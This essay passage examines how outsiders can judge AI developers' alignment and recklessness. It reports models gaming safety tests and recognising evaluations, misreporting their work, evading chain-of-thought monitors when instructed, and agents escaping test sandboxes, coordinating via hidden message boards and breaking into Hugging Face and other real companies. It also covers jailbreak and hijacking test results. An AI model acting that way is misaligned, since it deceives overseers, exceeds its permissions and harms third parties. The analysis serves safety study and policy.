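Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what it does. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models acting covertly against their developers' wishes. Covert actions fell substantially but didn't stop, and the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* says that the improvement partly reflected evaluation awareness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added or removed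 reasoning in which the model noted that it was in a test.

Other results suggest a weaker effect. The same paper cites a 2026 study in which Knecht and colleagues added or removed such remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The model may behave better because it suspects a test, or it may be likelier to suspect a test when the danger is obvious, in which case it would behave better in those episodes anyway. In one episode, a model guessed that the correct response to the test might be to refuse an instruction to pour something, and then poured it.

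Because of this disagreement, an inspector is unsure which version of the calculation applies to the model she is examining. Evidence from open-weight models may not apply to stronger ones, and she could settle the question only by observing how the model behaves outside tests.

### What the testers of GPT-6 Astra concluded

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, in September 2026. Companies publish a safety report called a system card with each major model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes Apollo's tests. On its face, Astra showed a large improvement in one simulated research task, falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

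Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence that it was aligned, or that it was misaligned, meaning the likelihood ratio of its results was close to 1. Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum reasoning effort, the figure for Astra rose to 50.6%. Apollo also had only three days for its evaluation.

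Earlier in 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results weren't reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

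OpenAI has a reasonable reply. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and let Astra and Sol each take the next step. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The replayed tasks were much closer to real work than most tests. A judge asked to tell the genuine record from Astra's simulated one was wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

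This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in everyday coding. It is weaker evidence that Astra is aligned, because OpenAI could exclude only the suspicions that the models wrote down, and none of the tasks gave Astra the kind of opportunity a patient misaligned model would wait for.

Evaluation awareness also makes bad results harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But if it can mistake real systems for simulated ones, as other companies' models have, the attacks are still substantial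 evidence.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that real users' models work with. This raised their score for how well audit conversations pass for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic tests, at least for cheating on coding tasks.

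An inspector who has a model's parameters can go further. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal workings until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This experiment is probably the best argument for white-box access. However, the method worked on a model that the researchers themselves had trained to react to tests, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* warns that tools that look for test awareness inside a model can mistake the format of a question for the model's recognition of a test.

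### When a model's reasoning gives less away

Most of what researchers know about evaluation awareness comes from reading models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. How much this reasoning reveals also makes a large difference to an audit. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and asked an AI auditor to find them by questioning alone. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its reasoning, the more often the auditor succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79.

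OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra came out, states that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating and has more control over what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning, so there may be nothing to read. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

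Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to evade its monitors, and they don't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. But OpenAI writes in the system card that if later models continue the trend, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

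Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by part of Astra's design, mostly because other companies might copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure the design isn't what gave Astra more control over its reasoning. If OpenAI is right, banning such designs wouldn't be enough to keep reasoning readable.

For Greywater, the trend means that the same clean chain of thought is weaker evidence each year. An outside analyst might never see one. Even Apollo, testing with OpenAI's cooperation, had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of an older model.

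### Whether an aligned AI inspector would do better

Because human inspectors struggle to judge alignment, one proposal is to have an AI system that its overseers already trust examine Greywater's parameters and report only "aligned" or "misaligned". Hendrycks and colleagues suggested something similar for checking what a data centre's chips are doing, but this system would assess the model itself.

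An AI inspector that can report only one word would reveal very few of Greywater's secrets. Scher similarly proposes AI reviewers that read a company's code and report only rule violations. An AI inspector could also hold thousands of conversations with the model and change its internals between them, which no human team has time to do. Overseers could run many copies of the inspector from the same starting point and compare their findings.

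Some evidence suggests that AI systems are already better than humans at this kind of work. In Shenoy and colleagues' game, human judges found a sabotaged project more suspicious than an honest one about 59% of the time. The best AI models did so 73% to 74% of the time, although they couldn't run experiments. The difference could be due to chance. AuditBench's investigator wasted much of its evidence, so a more capable one might get more from the same white-box tools.

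Suppose the inspector flags 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. If it clears Greywater's model, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, and a 20% probability of misalignment drops to about 3%. That result would be far more useful than a passed test. If the inspector flags the model, the probability rises to 69%.

All this assumes the overseers have established that the inspector is itself aligned. An inspector that was misaligned for unrelated reasons would do limited damage. The greater danger is that developers built it the same way as the model it examines. Suppose that whenever Greywater's model is misaligned, there is an 80% chance that the inspector has the same fault and clears it. The inspector would then clear 82% of misaligned models and 90% of aligned ones, and its approval would lower the suspicion only from 20% to about 19%. An inspector designed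 and trained differently would be much more useful, even if it were somewhat less capable.

Scher lists other requirements for an AI reviewer. It must be good enough at the work, and nobody should be able to talk it out of its rules, which is harder to guarantee when it has to read material prepared by the people under inspection. Inspectors also need to know that the review took place every time it should have, and on the right material. At Greywater, the owners could submit a well-behaved model and run a different one. Before relying on the review, inspectors would therefore need checks on which model a data centre has actually been running, of the kind that Baker and colleagues describe.

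Nobody could look up the inspector's 90% and 10% figures either. Researchers can measure an inspector's accuracy only on models whose faults they already know, which for now means faults they planted. Sheshadri and colleagues think such models may be easier to audit than models with more diffuse faults. For a system more capable than any so far, researchers would have no examples to measure against. Baker and colleagues make a related point about rules in general. Showing that a model has passed a technical test doesn't show that the test addresses the danger.

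A verdict with no reasons would also be hard to act on. If an American-built inspector called a Chinese model misaligned, China could reasonably ask whether the inspector was mistaken or loyal to its makers, and the rule that protected China's secrets would stop the inspector from explaining its verdict. Each country could send its own inspector, but if the two disagreed, neither government would have a reason to change its mind.

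A rival that means to act without Greywater's consent would also have to steal the parameters before its inspector could look at them, because the owners won't hand them over. Arnold's point about spying applies here too, because Greywater's government couldn't tell such an inspection from a theft.

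## What released models, outputs and leaks reveal about a rival's system

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so a rival doesn't have to steal them. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that many Chinese companies publish their models' parameters along with detailed technical reports, while most of the best American models remain closed. If Greywater's owners published theirs, a rival government could download the model and examine it for as long as it liked.

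The government would learn a lot about one finished model. But it wants to know whether the project is dangerous, and the project may already be working on a different model.

### What American testers measured in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

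In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its own restrictions. The American models answered 8%. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions to an AI agent working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions, and in the simulation some of them sent phishing emails or stole users' login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

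These results would help a company choose a chatbot, but they reveal little about a model's goals. Jailbreaking and hijacking tests measure how easily someone can get a model to follow malicious instructions, and a misaligned model could be dangerous without any. The censorship results are more relevant because they concern how the model answers ordinary questions. But a model that repeats the Party's line may be doing what its developers intended, and so be aligned with them.

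CAISI measured what it did partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to assess foreign systems' capabilities, adoption, security flaws and any foreign influence. Goals would also be much harder to test. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's cooperation, and still couldn't say whether the model was aligned. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and hijacking, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the CNAS report.

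Governments can test how a model behaves as well as what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to launch unauthorised attacks (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). CAISI's published work on Chinese models has mostly measured capability and security. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

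In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, only on cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 recent security flaws in the software Chrome uses to run JavaScript. It did not exploit any of them fully enough to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

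The one success is more informative than the 41 failures because it proves that Kimi K3 can carry out such an attack, at least on a weak, undefended network. The failures show only that it didn't succeed with the tools and budget these testers gave it, and someone who trained it further on security flaws might get better results.

### Tests that developers ran on each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's public models for misalignment. Such tests offer some evidence about a model's goals. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Anthropic's models the same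 day.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models tested seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that models schemed less than 25% of the time on average in deliberately extreme scenarios, a figure that cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary use.

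A rival government would find it hard to copy this exercise, because the two companies had agreed to it and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with some of their external safeguards switched off. The companies don't appear to have repeated it.

OpenAI ran a one-sided comparison in September 2026, using its internal benchmark of difficult office situations in which a model might expose confidential information or delete data. OpenAI's published figures imply that for every 100 such mistakes by its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra made 11 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made about 43. By OpenAI's own measure, then, Fable behaved much better than Sol. The comparison with Astra is less reliable, because OpenAI wrote the benchmark and was already using it while it trained Astra.

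Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic wrote over 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between two principles, and gave them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models often chose very differently, even when they came from the same company. A rival therefore can't assume that a company's unreleased model has the same priorities as its released ones.

### What a rival doesn't get to test

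A company may use its strongest model only internally. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that many of that year's known security incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. (Mint reprinted the article as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.) A foreign analyst with a ChatGPT subscription couldn't have tested those models.

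In a November system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale. That wording doesn't rule out an internal model having reached the level earlier. An intelligence recursion would start inside a company, so a rival most needs to know about the internal models.

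Unreleased models also affect comparisons between countries. CAISI's eight-month gap is between released models. If American companies' internal models were six months ahead of their released ones and Chinese companies' were one month ahead, the real gap would be 13 months. If those leads were reversed, it would be three months.

Safeguards added before release can also hide a model's abilities. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test built on those 41 browser flaws. But the public version refuses to write exploits. A Chinese analyst who gave it the same test would probably get mostly refusals, and if she counted them as failures, Astra would look weaker than Kimi K3, which scored 32%. American and British testers avoided this mistake by testing American models with the safeguards off, but a rival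 government can't ask OpenAI to turn them off.

A model may behave differently in a test than in use. The simulated network used to test Kimi K3 had no active defenders, which probably made the attack easier than a real one. At Greywater, the model might have the company's code, thousands of chips and weeks to work, none of which an outside tester would give it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones. A joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The report has a classified annex, so American agencies may know more than they have published.

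Developers could close some of these gaps by publishing their test results. SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found them for 31, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis added that the lack of a published result doesn't prove that no test was run. DeepSeek, for example, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but a foreign analyst has little way of checking.

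### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse on alignment tests. It wasn't always truthful with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

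Much of the article came from an on-the-record interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, so this was closer to a disclosure than a leak. That makes the facts in it more reliable, but OpenAI chose many of them.

The day before the article appeared, a rival government could have tested GPT-6 Astra, read its system card, and seen that OpenAI called it "our most aligned model yet". It knew that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It might have guessed that an update was coming, since OpenAI often launches products at its autumn developer conference. A reasonable analyst would have wrongly expected the update to behave about as well as Astra. Without the article, she would have noticed in October only that no update had appeared, which many commercial problems could explain.

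After the article, she knew that the model existed, roughly what was wrong with it, and that OpenAI had held it back. She still didn't know its test scores, whether OpenAI's staff were using it, or whether its deception served a hidden goal. Jain described the problem partly as a trade-off, because a model that stays within its instructions may also give up too easily. That makes the model sound more like an overeager assistant than a schemer, but it is also the explanation a company would prefer.

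OpenAI had more dangerous systems than GPT-6.1 Astra, and the danger continued after it shelved that model. The analyst could also have missed both facts. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training it had paused. It planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then also restarted training on its most capable models, this time without internet access.

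The new system card suggests that OpenAI didn't completely solve the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

The shelving is still some evidence that OpenAI takes care. It had to run the tests, believe the bad results and give up a planned launch. A developer that never ran such tests might have launched a model with the same faults. If rivals treated every admission like this as a reason for sabotage, developers would quickly stop making them.

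### If someone planted the leak

Suppose a newspaper reports, from unnamed sources, that Greywater's newest model failed its alignment tests and that the owners have shelved it. The analyst had put the chance of such a failure at 20%. Suppose also that the press reports 10% of real failures and mistakenly reports a failure for 0.5% of models that passed. The report is then 20 times as likely if the model failed as if it passed (a likelihood ratio of 20), so her estimate rises to 83%.

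Suppose a competitor plants false stories like this about 5% of projects, whatever their real results. The story would then appear for about 14.5% of models that failed and 5.5% of models that passed. The ratio falls to about 2.6, so her estimate rises only to 40%.

Greywater's owners could also plant the story themselves, to make a rival think Greywater was further behind than it was. If they did this for 20% of the models that passed and none that failed, the story would be about twice as likely to appear if the model had passed as if it had failed. The analyst should then lower her estimate of the chance that the model failed from 20% to about 11%. So the same article could be strong evidence of failure or mild evidence of success, depending on who she thinks is behind it.

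She can check that OpenAI's story had a named source and a quick confirmation, and that the company did go without its October release. Lying would also have been risky for OpenAI, because many employees knew the truth. But a government that had planted a story about its own laboratory could confirm it just as quickly, and would have less to fear from the laboratory's employees. A missing release would prove little, since the laboratory might be using the model in secret.

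### What a rival can safely conclude

A released model most reliably shows a rival's minimum capability. If Greywater's published model can break into a simulated company network, Greywater has at least that capability. The model is weaker evidence of what Greywater could build next, because it may have copied some of the ability from another developer's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way.

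Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have made innovations of their own. Even so, a developer that depends on distillation could slow down when the stronger models become harder to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives this as one reason the gap between Chinese and American models might grow from between three and six months to nine months.

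A developer whose public model is weak may have stronger ones it hasn't released, and a well-behaved public model is only weak evidence that the models its developer is training now are aligned. Published failures and cancelled launches are modest evidence that a developer is careful, if the analyst has reason to believe the reports.

An analyst can correctly conclude that a model is dangerous when it is already too late for preemption. If Greywater's owners have published the model's parameters, sabotaging the data centre won't remove the copies people have downloaded.

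## Whether a developer's conduct shows that it is reckless

An analyst who can't examine a developer's unreleased models may still be able to judge the people building them. When developers make reckless decisions, they usually do so in private meetings. Some of these decisions become public, but a developer that looks for its own mistakes and admits them gives outsiders more to criticize than one that does neither.

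### The usual warning signs

People who try to judge AI developers from outside mostly watch for the same things.

| Warning sign | How an outsider might notice | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late safety report | Comparing its date with the model's release date | An earlier report covers a very similar model |
| Shortened testing | Outside testers mention how long they had, or staff talk to reporters | Automated tests run faster than they used to |
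| Weakened commitments | Comparing versions of a published policy | The old promise was impractical |
| Departures of safety staff | Resignation letters and social media posts | A better offer elsewhere |
| Whistleblower complaints | Court filings, regulators or the press | A personal grievance |
| Poor security | Breach reports | Most large companies have breaches |
| Undisclosed incidents | Victims or journalists find out | The company thought the event was harmless |

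Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety information. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to do work that had once taken months. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders gained access to a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users.

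Outsiders depend on the developer, or on someone inside it, for nearly all of this evidence. For example, nobody could catch Greywater's owners weakening a safety policy if they had never published one.

### How the AI Safety Index turns signs into grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026, the newest edition) grades nine AI developers. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how well its whistleblowing policy protects employees. They used company documents, news reports, test results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

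Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They graded each company against a fixed standard rather than against its competitors, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers and averages them for each area, so a B (3.0) and two Cs (2.0 each) would average 2.33, a C+. The overall grade is the average of the six areas.

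Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, up from a D in the previous edition. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced systems, no company scored above a D+ and six got an F.

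The overall grade combines factors that are not equally relevant to preemption. xAI's F for current harms partly reflects reports that people used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. That is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence about whether xAI would lose control of an intelligence recursion. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised.

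The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it can't verify their claims, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work. Reviewers had almost no information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

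Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

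Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing the structure of its safety policy. Its levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Stronger models had appeared before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and it thought one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels would need. It could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

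Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also cited competition as a reason, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

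In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances.

One of the Index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. They worried that if each company's promise depends on what its competitors do, they will all keep lowering their safety standards.

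I think the reviewers are right about the incentives, because if every company waits for the others to stop, nobody stops. But withdrawing the promise is weak evidence that Anthropic is reckless. A careful company that expected to break its promise ought to say so, while a reckless one could have left the promise in place and decided, whenever a test was ambiguous, that its model hadn't reached the next level. Critics noticed the change because the promise was specific and Anthropic withdrew it publicly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July, so critics have had to keep checking.

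The change matters to a rival government even if Anthropic is careful. Before February, the rival had some reason to expect Anthropic to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and now it has less.

### Four developers whose agents entered real systems

Developers often test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real organisations' systems during such tests.

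OpenAI had warnings well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. On 26 May an agent used the same program to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

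On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing. The leaders handling the problem didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

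The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether they could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. While searching for answers, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. From 11 July they combined these with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, eventually on 41 of them. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

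Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after its agents had broken into part of its internal network. Its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, alongside an independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. That left out the weeks when its staff missed the warnings, and those weeks matter most for judging OpenAI's conduct.

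OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

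Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm running the tests. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

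Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, in tests that Irregular also ran. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the others. Google says that in each case Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, but Google confirmed them publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

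The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google had informed the three companies and the federal authorities. Google thought it didn't need to make a public announcement because Gemini had done no damage, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look.

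Meta had disclosed its own case by late August. It said its model hadn't escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack.

| Developer | Index grade | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | C | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
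| Google | C | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta | D+ | During pre-release testing | Late July | By 26 August |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− | None reported by mid-September | | |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | None reported by mid-September | | |

### Whether the grades predicted anything

The Index is a fair test because its evidence stopped on 3 June, before any of these break-ins became public. Poor grades did not predict the break-ins. The four best-graded companies all reported break-ins, and the other five reported none. If break-ins had struck four of the nine companies at random, the chance of hitting exactly the top four would have been 1 in 126.

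That doesn't mean good safety practices cause break-ins. The cases are connected, since Irregular was involved in testing for all four companies and several of them had the same problems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures.

The four companies also have some of the most capable models, and they test them more than other developers do. The Index's reviewers found little or nothing to assess in the testing done by Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Thorough testing earns a company a better grade, but it also gives the company more chances to have an accident, such as during a hacking test.

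The grades didn't predict how quickly companies came forward either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B− for information sharing. OpenAI admitted its role a day after discovering it, while Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. Meta, with a D+, disclosed its case more than three weeks before Google did. With so few companies, this mismatch could easily be chance.

The events inside OpenAI in May and June were the best predictors of the Hugging Face breach. An employee who had seen the message board and the decision to let the test continue would have had good reason to expect trouble. Outsiders learned about those events in August, more than a month after the breach.

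### Why openness can look like recklessness

An incident enters the public record only if the developer finds and discloses it, or if a victim or journalist finds it first. This can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. If a careful developer has two incidents a year, finds 90% of them and discloses 80% of those, it will report about 1.4 a year on average. If a careless developer has ten, finds 20% and discloses 25% of those, it will report 0.5. The careful developer reports almost three times as many incidents, although it has a fifth as many.

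Anthropic's review shows how easily incidents can stay hidden. Six of its 141,006 test runs led to break-ins. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, Anthropic's record would probably have looked as clean as DeepSeek's.

Aviation has the same problem. In 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended, if anything, to have lower passenger death rates. Fatal crashes are so rare that the relationship is uncertain, but safety researchers often attribute it to reporting, because an airline that records its near misses can learn from them.

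American aviation regulators have tried to reduce the penalties for honesty. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes to a NASA programme that removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise someone for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days. AI developers have no similar arrangement with rival governments.

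Counting incidents can make a developer look worse when it improves its reporting. On 16 September, OpenAI released a new framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misaligned behaviour, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). An analyst who simply counted incidents would have concluded that OpenAI had suddenly become more dangerous, and would also have had to count its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month against it.

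Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer, Greywater, is reckless. In any given year, careful developers have a 50% chance of reporting an incident, because they look hard for them, and reckless ones have a 25% chance. If Greywater reports an incident, the analyst should lower her estimate to about 11%. If it reports nothing, she should raise it to about 27%. These numbers are invented, and with different ones a report could raise her estimate instead. She can't tell whether a report should raise or lower it without some idea of how hard Greywater looks for incidents.

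She would learn more from how an incident came to light. At OpenAI, a victim noticed the break-in before the company did, and staff had already missed several warnings. That is harder to excuse than an incident a company finds by searching its own records. However, Anthropic started searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after its own earliest break-in. Google didn't find its break-ins itself, and then kept them from the public.

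Until embedded evaluators are common, the analyst has to rely heavily on employees who are willing to talk about details like these.

### Which employees the law protects

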